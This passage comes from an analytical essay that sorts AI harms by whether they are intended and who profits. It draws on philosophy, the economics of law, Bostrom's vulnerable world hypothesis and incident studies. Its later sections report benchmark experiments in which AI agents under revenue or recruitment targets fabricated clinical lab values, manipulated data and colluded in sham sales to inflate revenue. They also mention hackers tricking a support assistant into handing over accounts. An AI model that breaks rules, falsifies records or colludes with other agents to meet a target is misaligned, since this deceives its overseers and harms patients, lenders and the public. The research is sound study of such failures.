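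It is harder to say whether an AI system can profit. A system that copies itself to another company's servers may get more computing power and so achieve more of what it is pursuing. In that limited sense it gains, and researchers can measure how much. Whether anything is better or worse *for* the system is an open question about its welfare. We can sort harms without answering it if we count only the gains of people and organisations and note the system's aims separately, as with intention. If an AI agent steals money that ends up in its owner's account, the owner benefits. If it steals computing power that no person ever uses, nobody gains from the theft, though the developer may still have saved money on containment.

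Profit here means money, time, power or position that a person could in principle use for something else. Satisfaction should not count. A terrorist whose bomb fails to go off has lost something he wanted, but not a profit in this sense. If getting what one wants counted as profit, everyone who intends a harm would profit from it, and the questions of who intends a harm and who profits from it would no longer be separate.

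### Does profit show intent?

Someone who gains from a harm has a motive for it but does not necessarily intend it. A company that sells deepfake detection software does better when fraud spreads, and Meta has earned money from advertisements that scammers placed. Neither fact alone shows that the company wants people to be defrauded. The creators whom Critch and Russell accuse of "willful indifference" may gain nothing from the harm itself, only from the activity that causes it or from skipping precautions.

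Political philosophers have argued about how benefit relates to intention when discussing structural injustice, in which ordinary social arrangements leave some groups open to domination or deprivation. The best-known example comes from Iris Marion Young. Sandy has to move because her landlord is selling the building. She can't find a home she can afford and may end up homeless, even if nobody she deals with has broken a rule. Young held that such injustices generally result from many people pursuing their own interests, most of them decently.

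Maeve McKeown thinks this lets powerful people off too lightly. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), she divides structural injustice into three types. It is *pure* if nobody intends it, could foresee it, or has the power to remedy it. She doubts any such cases exist, though climate change might be one if tackling it means replacing the whole economic system. It is *avoidable* if the outcome is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* if "the unjust outcomes are intended because powerful agents benefit from it" and those agents therefore keep it going when they could end it.

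Housing is McKeown's example of avoidable injustice. She writes that landlords benefit from high rents but not from homelessness, and that governments could do much more to prevent it. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Yet her own account of power suggests that landlords may gain from homelessness. Tenants do what landlords ask because they know they could be evicted, and she notes that adequate public housing would give them an alternative. If nobody risked homelessness, tenants could bargain harder and rents might fall. That would mean landlords benefit from homelessness, or at least from the threat of it, in a way many of them have never thought about.

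Her example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour. She argues that multinational clothing companies keep wages low by lobbying and by writing lax standards for themselves. Low wages are a means to their profits and so pass the failure test for intent. The companies don't need workers to burn in factory fires, although they may pay less for shirts if a supplier skimps on fire exits. The same industry can therefore produce one harm that is intended and another that is a side effect of skimping on precautions, and benefit in both cases.

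McKeown's "because" is ambiguous. If the benefit is the companies' own reason for keeping wages low, they intend the low wages. If the benefit is only an observer's reason for thinking the companies intend them, the inference is weak, as the example of the landlords shows. She seems to mean the first, since she says powerful agents want people to stay vulnerable so that the exploitation can continue. But that intention has to be shown from what the agents plan and do.

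Bufacchi complains that McKeown gives no account of intention, and the omission matters more because McKeown's three types differ in degree of intention. He also fears that the idea of deliberate injustice gives up what made structural injustice distinctive, which is that it arises from the circumstances in which people act and no single person is responsible. Once an agent's intentions enter the account, he writes, "we are back in the realm of personal injustice". Bulgan and Gentile (2024), who edited the symposium on McKeown's book in which he raised these objections, report in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* that two other critics there had similar doubts. One, Rossella De Bernardi, asks whether an injustice is still structural if identifiable agents can intentionally cause or change it.

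McKeown gives a partial answer in her chapter. A clothing company can keep wages low only because governments, police forces, banks and shoppers go along with it, and the outcome is rarely exactly what any of them wanted. She replies to the objection that this makes the injustice accidental by arguing that trying to perpetuate an injustice can be blameworthy even when the attempt doesn't go as planned. This explains how structure and intention can both play a part in the same case. It doesn't provide the missing account of intention, though the failure test could provide much of it.

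Jude Browne, her co-editor, instead reserves "structural" for injustice that nobody can trace to a culprit, and studies how such injustice can turn into the kind that involves fault. This often happens with AI products, when a harm begins with nobody at fault and a manager later learns of it and decides to leave it alone.

Bufacchi also borrows a warning about power from the political scientist Keith Dowding. People sometimes fail to defend their interests because they can't organise themselves, and whoever gains from that may simply be lucky. On Dowding's view, the beneficiaries exercise power only if they deliberately change other people's incentives, for instance so that they don't organise. An AI company that pays its critics to keep quiet is therefore using power, but one that grows rich while its critics squabble is just lucky.

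Knowing who benefits from a harm does not show why it occurs. The social theorist Jon Elster made this point against his fellow Marxists in an essay in Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986). Marxists often explained an institution by pointing out that it served the ruling class. Elster objected that the benefit might be an accident, or that the institution and the benefit might share a cause. Night work, for example, could make people lonely and also leave them awake at three in the morning with only a chatbot to talk to. The chatbot company's income would then rise along with loneliness without either causing the other.

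Elster argued that a benefit can explain a pattern of behaviour only if some feedback mechanism connects them, so that the behaviour's earlier results help to keep it going. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we don't always need to know the mechanism. If social mobility *always* appeared when it would make a society richer, that regularity would be enough to explain a particular case. Elster conceded that this was hard to fault in principle, but said that in practice there were usually too few cases to establish such a law. Capitalism, for example, had arisen only once. He thought researchers would do better to look for the mechanism.

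With software, investigators can sometimes find the kind of feedback Elster asked for. The automated product tests at the imaginary X-corp are an example, since they keep whatever brings growth. The benefit explains the harm in this case, although nobody at the company planned the harm. An investigator who found such a loop would have shown why the harm persists, but would still have to ask who knew about it.

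### What blameless beneficiaries owe

Someone can gain money from a harm they neither intended nor caused. According to the *beneficiary-pays principle*, people who benefit from wrongdoing can owe something to its victims even if they are blameless. Daniel Butt defended this principle in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing roughly that if we sincerely think an injustice should never have happened, we can't consistently keep what we gained from it while its victims go uncompensated.

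Suppose Deborah Del Mastro's caller had sent $1,000 of her money to his sister, who believed it was part of his wages. The sister would have done nothing wrong, but few people would say she could keep the money once she knew where it came from.

The main objection is that this bases a duty on luck. The sister didn't ask for the money and had no reason to refuse it. Another woman on her street may have won $1,000 in a lottery that week. They are equally innocent and better off by the same amount, so why should only one of them owe Del Mastro anything? If victims need help, perhaps everyone who can afford it should contribute. Defenders can limit the debt to the gain itself, so that paying it leaves nobody worse off than if the wrong had never happened, but that doesn't explain why the sister is the one who owes it.

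One explanation, from Christian Barry and David Wiens in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), is that innocent beneficiaries have a special duty to the victims only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. As long as the sister keeps the $1,000, Del Mastro is without it. The lottery winner's prize doesn't sustain the harm, and neither do the fees of a company that sells scam-detection software, even though it would have no customers without scammers.

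This makes the principle easier to defend but also narrower. For instance, it is unclear whether the principle covers the subscribers who each save $6 a year because a developer left out a precaution. Their payments help keep the product on sale, but no single subscription makes a noticeable difference. The principle also applies only where someone has done wrong. If people lose their jobs to automation and nobody acted wrongly in introducing it, the principle gives them no claim on those who gained. Any case for sharing the gains would have to rest on something else, such as need or a fair division of what the economy produces.

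## The four combinations and the governance tool each suggests

Combining the questions of intent and profit gives a grid with four cells. A harm counts as intended if at least one person or organisation intends it. It counts as profitable only if someone gains from the harm itself, or gains by skipping a precaution they knew about or should have known about. Gain from the activity alone doesn't count, because almost every AI product earns money for somebody and so almost every harm would be profitable. Whoever gains must also have contributed to the harm or been able to prevent it, so a bombing isn't profitable just because glaziers are paid to replace the windows.

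| | Profitable to someone | Profitable to no one |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A caller clones a daughter's voice and robs her mother. Suggested tool: penalties and removal of gains | A man who hates his city uses an AI system to help him poison its water. Suggested tool: technical control |
| Unintended | A company tests self-driving cars with one operator instead of two, and a car kills a pedestrian. Suggested tool: liability, or redistribution where the harm is a lawful shift of income | A developer pays for every known safeguard, and its model still shuts down a hospital's computers through a flaw nobody foresaw. Suggested tool: technical control |

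No single author appears to have proposed this grid. It combines ideas from published taxonomies of AI risk, theories of structural injustice and the economics of law. Critch and Russell ask whether a harm was deliberate, but not who profits. McKeown considers both intention and benefit in distinguishing pure, avoidable and deliberate injustices, which she also discusses in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). Hadshar, in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, uses a two-by-two diagram to show whether humans or AIs end up with power and whether anyone sought it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), classify harms by whether they are unforeseen, foreseen or intended and by how many people are needed to cause them, and recommend policies for each class.

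Economists of law have long matched harms with remedies. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation using four factors, such as whether the injurer could pay. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), he sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when enforcers intervene and who they are, and argues that the best way to deter a harm depends on the kind of harm.

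### Why each cell suggests its tool

The scam caller acts for money, so the obvious remedy is to make the call unprofitable. Taking back his gains is not enough. In the invented example from earlier, he spends $200 to get $5,000. If the police catch one such caller in ten and only recover the money, he still makes $4,300 on average (0.9 × 5,000 − 200). An additional fine would have to exceed $43,000 to remove that profit, because he would pay it only one time in ten. If the police caught half of all callers, a fine of just over $4,600 would be enough.

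This arithmetic doesn't apply to the man who wants to poison his city. He has no gains to confiscate, and if he expects to die or doesn't mind prison, no penalty will deter him. Some people with such plans do fear prison, but a safeguard has to stop the ones who don't. Developers can train a model to refuse to help him, or limit who may use it.

Uber's managers did not want anyone to die, but they saved money and time on precautions. Liability can turn such savings into losses. In the earlier example, a company saved half a million dollars on average by skipping a precaution against a 1% chance of an accident. If a court would also make the company pay victims $100 million after an accident, skipping the precaution would cost the company half a million dollars on average.

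For that to happen, victims must be able to trace their injuries to the company. When an insurer replaces its claims clerks with software, the cause is easy to trace, but if the insurer has acted lawfully, a court has no wrong to remedy. Some of the wages the clerks lose become the insurer's profits or its customers' savings. A tax or transfer can return part of that money to the clerks.

The developer whose model shut down the hospital already wanted to prevent the accident and had paid for the safeguards it knew about. It needed better ones, such as tests that find hidden flaws or a faster way to halt the system. Technical control therefore appears twice in the grid, for different purposes. A safeguard against the poisoner has to withstand someone trying to defeat it, while one for the hospital has to make the system more reliable or limit the damage when it fails.

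### The argument behind the grid

These pairings rest on an argument:

1. Every AI harm has a definite cell.
2. The cell fixes the motives of those who could prevent the harm.
3. Each tool works by acting on a particular motive or on its absence.
4. Therefore, the cell predicts which tool will work.

"Works" could mean that a tool reduces harm, compensates victims, or is feasible, meaning that some authority could and would put it into practice. A tool can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family compensated them but did not prevent her death. A worldwide ban on a dangerous kind of software might prevent a great deal of harm, but only if some authority could enforce it.

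Here a tool works if it makes harms fewer or smaller. Redistribution is judged mainly by whether it compensates the people harmed, since a tax that supports displaced clerks does not keep them in their jobs. The grid does not show whether a tool is feasible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say the same of their own classification, which identifies policies that would reduce a class of risk if someone implemented them, but not whether anyone will.

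The premise that every harm has a definite cell would be false if people who agreed on the definitions and on all the facts of a case still put it in different cells. Disagreement caused by vague reporting would not be enough to disprove it. Hadshar's diagram raises a harder problem, because she treats both axes as messy spectrums and expects most scenarios to involve some deliberate power-seeking and some drift. Breaking such a scenario into separate harms and sorting each one might save the premise, but "power concentration" would then no longer have its own cell.

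The people who could prevent a harm may have different motives, even when the grid puts that harm in a single cell. Deborah Del Mastro's phone call comes close to such a case. The caller wanted her money, while the company that sold him voice-cloning software only saved money on consent checks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the people who create a risk often have the most leverage over it, but that almost anyone could in principle help to reduce it. The grid therefore has to sort each party's part in a harm separately, which here suggests penalties for the caller and liability for the company.

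In her chapter *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown argues that people's social positions give them interests but don't force them to act on those interests. A landlord can side with tenants, for example, even though he may lose money. Similarly, the grid can show what a company would give up by preventing a harm, but not whether its managers would be willing to give it up.

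The weakest premise is that each tool depends on a motive, because technical controls often reduce harm whatever anyone wants. A locked door keeps out both a thief and a guest who has the wrong room. A voice-cloning product that reliably checked for consent would stop many scammers, even though the grid matches their crimes with penalties. Prison can also prevent crimes by confining people whom the threat of prison failed to deter.

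The premise is more plausible if it covers only penalties and liability, which prevent harm mainly by changing what people expect to gain or lose. The grid would then show where there are few such expectations to change and prevention depends mostly on technical control, but not that technical control is useless elsewhere. Incentives can also backfire. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the prospect of blame encourages people to conceal risks as well as to avoid creating them.

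Even if the premises are true, a harm's combination of intent and profit can at best narrow the choice of governance tools. For unintended, profitable harms, the choice between liability and redistribution depends on whether victims can trace the cause and whether anyone did wrong, and neither can be determined from intent or profit.

### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the main precedent for matching types of danger with remedies. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones. The urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

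His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals or at making states cooperate. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

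Malicious individuals create one type of vulnerability. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. Deterrence would not be enough even if every one of them was certain to be caught.

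Changing people's minds would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, going from 8,000 to 4,000 makes little difference.

His remedy is preventive policing, with surveillance close enough that police can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

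In another type, powerful actors have an incentive to strike first, as when nuclear rivals can no longer count on being able to retaliate. Better domestic policing would not solve this and might make wars between states worse. Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to disarm every state and verify that it has disarmed. He adds that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a similar problem if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

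A vulnerability can also come from many actors who each do slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom guesses that if a harmful action saved people even 1% of their annual income, half the world might take it. Since such damage builds up slowly, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. A global institution might still have to compel reluctant states to cooperate.

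The remaining type is accidental. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a strange form of matter. More caution could help, but only if less careful people don't soon repeat the experiment.

Three of these types fit the grid fairly well. The malicious individuals mostly belong with the poisoner, although Bostrom also mentions extortionists, who want money. The many small polluters profit from harm they don't intend, and holding them to account afterwards resembles liability. The physics accident is unintended and profits no one. But a state that strikes first intends the harm and gains security from it, so the grid suggests penalties. The state may respond to incentives, as the scam caller may, but penalties need an authority that can impose them, and states have no police force above them. Bostrom therefore calls for global governance instead.

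Bostrom also gives a case that tests whether every harm fits a definite cell. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

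Bostrom imagines that the calculation about the atmosphere had been wrong, which looks like a pure accident. But suppose the scientists had known of a 1% chance of disaster and would have needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Nobody would have intended to destroy the world, but skipping the precaution would have given them a strategic advantage. The grid would then class the harm as profitable to someone rather than to no one, even though the explosion was the same. Bostrom also treats this version as an incentive problem. He reserves the accidental type for cases in which even people who could coordinate would have gone ahead. Classifying such a disaster therefore requires knowing what the decision-makers knew and whom they feared.

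### Objections to the remedies

Critics have focused on the surveillance. Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that Bostrom's paper shows where embracing security thinking uncritically can lead. They write that a threat is usually direct and urgent, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so treating every possible risk as a threat could make emergency measures permanent. They also warn that powerful groups may present their own interests as those of humanity.

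Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never be reformed. He says he is not judging whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system. But he writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose order on everyone else. A remedy for malicious individuals could therefore concentrate power, a harm that belongs elsewhere in the grid and needs its own remedy.

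Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of would-be destroyers, so reducing totalitarianism would also reduce the danger. A novel can illustrate this mechanism but can't show how common it is. If he is right, a governance tool can change the motives that the grid takes as given. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify black balls before drawing them.

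Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, looks for a remedy that would preserve most of the benefits of a liberal society. He argues that markets provide too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He considers taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, perhaps through an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. He admits this would be complicated, since the same models may also bring large public benefits, and future harms are different from immediate ones. Such a tax would collect money, as redistribution does, but it would aim to make harmful conduct more expensive, as liability does. Victims would not have to prove who caused their losses, though someone would still have to estimate the danger to set the rate.

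## Misuse and misalignment

Misuse and misalignment are harder to place in the grid than they look. People who misuse an AI system mean to do harm and usually want something in return, but some gain nothing, and somebody else usually built the tool they used. A misaligned system does harm that its developer never wanted and that seems to benefit nobody, but the developer may have saved money by not testing it properly.

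### Four motives for misuse

Misuse is intended by definition, but whether it is also profitable depends on what the person wants.

Fraud is clearly meant to profit the fraudster. Deborah Del Mastro's caller wanted her money. Many state operations belong in the same cell. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes hackers working for North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who used ChatGPT to help them trick people in the defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency sectors. Profit here includes power and position as well as money, so stolen cryptocurrency counts, and so do stolen military secrets, which give a government an advantage over its rivals.

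Cruelty usually brings no such gain. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, ran ordinary photographs of girls at their school through a "nudify" app, which makes fake naked pictures of real people. The pictures then spread through messaging groups. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss the case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. The students gained nothing they could use for something else, unless standing among their friends counts as profit, which would stretch the term a long way. Like the man who wants to poison his city, they belong in the cell for harms that are intended but profit no one. Unlike him, schoolchildren usually fear punishment, so penalties may deter them even though there is no profit to take away.

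Attacks for a cause can fall in either cell. Antisemitic groups once labelled pictures of portable ovens so that Google's image search would show them to anyone looking for a "Jewish baby stroller", and nobody earned anything from it. Hoffmann also describes right-wing trolls who mass-reported TikTok videos by minority creators to make the platform's automated moderation remove them. A political movement that silences its opponents like this may gain influence that it can use for other purposes.

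Motives can differ even within one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) describes how hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant in April 2026 into giving them control of Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. Some of the stolen accounts soon carried pro-Iranian messages, and others were up for sale. Repairing the assistant would stop all of the hackers, but taking away their earnings would discourage only those selling accounts.

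### The company behind the tool

The provider of a misused system has its own place in the grid. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan made hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs software. The company presumably did not want this and would have lost very little if those users had left, so its part in the harm was unintended. If it saved money by skipping a precaution, its part belongs in the unintended and profitable cell, although the users' part was intended and profited no one.

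This raises the problem of which precautions should count. Hoffmann points out that a safeguard against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, will probably block some honest emails too, because a model often can't detect how the user intends to use the text. As of 2025, a system that nobody could misuse would often have been barely useful for legitimate purposes. Every provider also knows that not selling its product would certainly prevent misuse. If that counted as a precaution, every provider would count as profiting from every misuse of its product. The test makes sense only for precautions that a reasonable provider would take. Such a provider would probably check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, but it wouldn't refuse to write any emails at all.

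Some providers intend their systems to do harm. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, compare such a system to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which its owner can still use to hit someone. They add that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may change, so they would also consider what the user is able to do.

Hoffmann makes the same distinction between builders and users in a list of six ways in which AI causes harm. Three are intentional:

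- *Harm by design* comes from systems that developers build for harmful purposes. The examples include military targeting systems, whose harm may be lawful, and online marketplaces that allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own brands.
- In *misuse*, only the user means harm.
- In *attacks on AI systems*, an outsider manipulates a system that neither its developer nor its operator meant to be harmful.

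The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures* are errors, malfunctions and biased results.
- In *failures of human oversight*, the people who should catch an error let it through. Voice-recognition software marked 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Its human reviewers still declared more than half of those invalid, and the British government cancelled people's visas on the strength of their decisions.
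- *Integration harm* occurs when a working system does damage in the setting where people use it. A scheduling program at Starbucks saved the company money but left workers with constantly changing shifts and unpredictable pay.

Hoffmann's list leaves out who profits from a harm, as the Starbucks case shows. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause its staff hardship. But if the savings came from changing shifts at short notice, Starbucks gained from the harm itself. If it could have given people more notice at a modest cost, it saved money by not taking a precaution. Either way, the harm was unintended and profitable. By contrast, a visa wrongly cancelled because reviewers trusted a machine too much may have profited no one.

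Researchers also disagree about where harm by design ends and misuse begins. Hoffmann puts nudify apps under harm by design, but Jiao and colleagues code the Almendralejo case, in which students used such an app on classmates, as malicious use. Allmendinger and colleagues have coders record whether a system was working within the purpose its provider advertises, and a nudify app that undresses a classmate probably was. These answers are compatible, because Jiao and colleagues classify what the students did and the other two classify what the developer built. The grid can include both answers by sorting each party separately. The students meant harm and gained nothing. A seller who advertises the app as a way to undress people without their consent intends the harm and profits from it.

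Outsiders often can't tell which kind of provider they are dealing with. Hoffmann tested the six categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. AI failures contributed to 89 of the incidents. In another 48, almost a quarter of the sample, the reports did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. The harm was intended either way, but the provider's cell remains unknown.

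Hoffmann writes that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and assumes that borderline harms were unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default guards against people's tendency, which Knobe found, to call bad side effects intentional. It also means some harms may count as unintentional only because a company did not disclose its plans.

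### Counting misuse

Allmendinger and colleagues produced the largest recent count by combining three databases, and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused, so their main results cover 1,901 incidents in which a company had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event.

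Two language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of them. One label separates intended use from misuse. The coder first states the purpose the provider gives for the system. A harm is "within purpose" if someone used the system for that purpose, even if the system made an error or was badly designed. It is "misuse" if someone used the system in a way that did not fit the purpose. The coder then records whether the misuse was by the organisation running the system, a user or a third party, but does not judge whether the provider could have foreseen it.

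Intended use differs from intended harm. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a missile that hits its target may both be working within their purpose, but only the second harm is intended. Someone may also hurt people by accident when relying on a system for a job it was never meant to do. This is misuse in the codebook's sense, but not in the sense of doing harm on purpose.

Allmendinger and colleagues report results for broad types of risk, but not how many incidents fell on each side of this line or how well the coders agreed about it. One of the types, "malicious actors and misuse", is close to deliberate misuse. It covers incidents in which a person deliberately used AI to do harm, while those in which the system failed or misbehaved on its own go under other types.

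Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match with company filings. Failures of AI systems account for 13% of all incidents and 30% of the matched ones. The shares differ mainly because the coders could not name a provider or operator of the system in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents. Researchers who studied only listed companies would conclude that misuse is a minor problem. The missing names also matter for governance, because regulators and victims need to know whom to fine or sue.

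The coders were fairly consistent. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.88 and 0.90 for the type of risk. Between the larger model and a human coder, it was 0.92 across all the labels for 100 incidents. Two models from the same company may share biases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement with the human, but there was only one human coder.

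Jiao and colleagues had members of their team do the coding, and agreement was lower. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders scored 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, when naming the main failure behind each harm. By convention, firm conclusions require a score above 0.80, and 0.67 is about the lowest that supports tentative ones. The distinction between improper and malicious use, which depends on what the user meant to do, was among those that caused the most disagreement. This is evidence against the premise that every harm has a definite cell, although vague news reports may have caused some of the disagreement.

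*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that a database gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of AI harm even if it counts some incidents twice, because so many harms go unreported.

That reasoning, from a 2026 paper, applies to totals, not shares. If journalists would rather write about deepfakes than scheduling software, as Hoffmann suspects, misuse will make up too large a share of any database built from the news.

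The filings also suggest why providers may do little about fraud. In 42% of the matched fraud incidents, the company had not told investors about this type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next report. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because the losses usually fall on the victims rather than the company, for instance when scammers advertise on Facebook. This remains an interpretation, because their data covered only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost those companies. If it is right, a provider can save money by skipping a check against fraud, since it bears little of the resulting loss.

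### The usual view of misalignment

Incident databases are less useful for studying misalignment, because news reports rarely reveal what a system was pursuing. Most AI failures look like plain errors. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police then handcuffed him. Nothing suggests the detector had an aim of its own.

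Misalignment is usually placed in the cell for harms that nobody intends and nobody profits from. By definition, a misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not want it to have. (A system that someone has secretly made loyal to himself is different, because he does want its aims.) The harm also tends to lose the developer money and damage its reputation. Placing misalignment in this cell suggests technical control as the response.

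One objection is that developers do profit. They earn money from the activity that creates the risk, and they save money and time when they release a system without testing it fully. Hoffmann writes that developers are much less likely to pay for costly measures, such as testing in real-world conditions or audits after release, unless required to. In the grid, only the savings from skipped precautions count as profit, not the income, so a misaligned system whose developer skipped precautions belongs in the unintended and profitable cell, next to Uber's crash.

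Another objection is that the system may do harm as a means to its goal. Such harm looks more like something planned than an accident, even though no person planned it. Experiments on AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are relevant to both objections.

### Models under pressure to hit a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 simulated workplaces. Each gives the agent a role, a set of rules, a task and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, and the other 25 narrowly miss the cut-off on a laboratory test. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated those 25 results as data-entry errors, without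 any evidence, and replaced them with numbers that qualified.

Each scenario has two versions with the same files and rules. One orders the agent to reach the target, and the other only explains why reaching it would be good. Four language models judged what the agent did in each run, and Li and colleagues counted a run as misaligned if the median score indicated an intentional violation. At least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was an intentional violation in 96.5% of runs, but no human checked their verdicts.

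Most of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs, but the rates varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 broke them in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Models sometimes broke the rules even when the prompt didn't demand success. GPT-5.5 did so in 25% of runs when the prompt only described the target and in 17.5% when it demanded success, though the difference is small given 40 runs of each kind.

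Ignorance of the rules explains little of this behavior. Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own misaligned runs, and seven of the eleven models with such runs called at least 82% of them unethical. Similarly, in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under high pressure argued that the goal was important enough to justify breaking a rule, whereas in a low-pressure comparison the agent refused.

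The scenarios are artificial, because their designers deliberately made targets conflict with rules and left loopholes in some of the simulated workplaces. Small changes to a scenario's story also affected the results greatly. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application that involved nearly the same analysis. Li and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real jobs. The comparison between models is more reliable, because every model faced the same 40 scenarios.

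Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate of misalignment fell in five cases and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6% to 21% between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40% to 63% between versions 4.1 and 4.20.

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026) tests more recent models in a simulated coffee trade, where AI agents run two farms, two roasting companies and two shops. When the agents only had to earn as much as they could over 90 days, the researchers saw no misconduct. None of the models tested even messaged the rival roaster.

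The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. In the prompt, they told each agent that it would lose its position if it missed the target, that nothing else mattered for its evaluation, and that it could decide how to meet the target. In all three runs where GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two companies sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price. Each could record $30,000 in revenue, although neither was any better off.

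Whether this happened depended on the other company's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro cooperated with Astra in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, replying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

Adding one sentence to the prompt stopped the sham sales between the two Astra agents. This worked in three runs out of three, both with a warning that an auditor would review the transactions and with a statement that such trades were fraud and not allowed. The agents then tried to meet the target by selling real coffee below cost, but missed it.

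Three runs per condition are very few, and the prompt came close to inviting abuse. It did not forbid sham sales, and one could argue that Astra just found a good move that the game's rules allowed. The agents in Li and colleagues' scenarios, by contrast, broke explicit rules they had been given. But Sonnet received the same prompt as Astra and declined, so the prompt alone does not explain the result.

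### Who profits when an agent cheats?

These experiments weaken the claim that nobody could have prevented the harm. One developer's model committed no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, so a low violation rate was achievable by 2026, though nobody outside the company knows what that required. A business that gave Astra a hard revenue target today without telling it not to commit fraud would be skipping a known precaution.

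That precaution would cost almost nothing, however, and the business would have a different reason to leave it out. In the simulation, Astra's roaster took in about $34,500 on average with the sham sales and about $17,300 after the audit warning, and its net income fell from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065. If a real company had shown lenders the larger revenue figure, it would have gained from the false sales, even if its owners had not planned the fraud or known about it. The harm would be unintended and profitable even if they had saved nothing on precautions.

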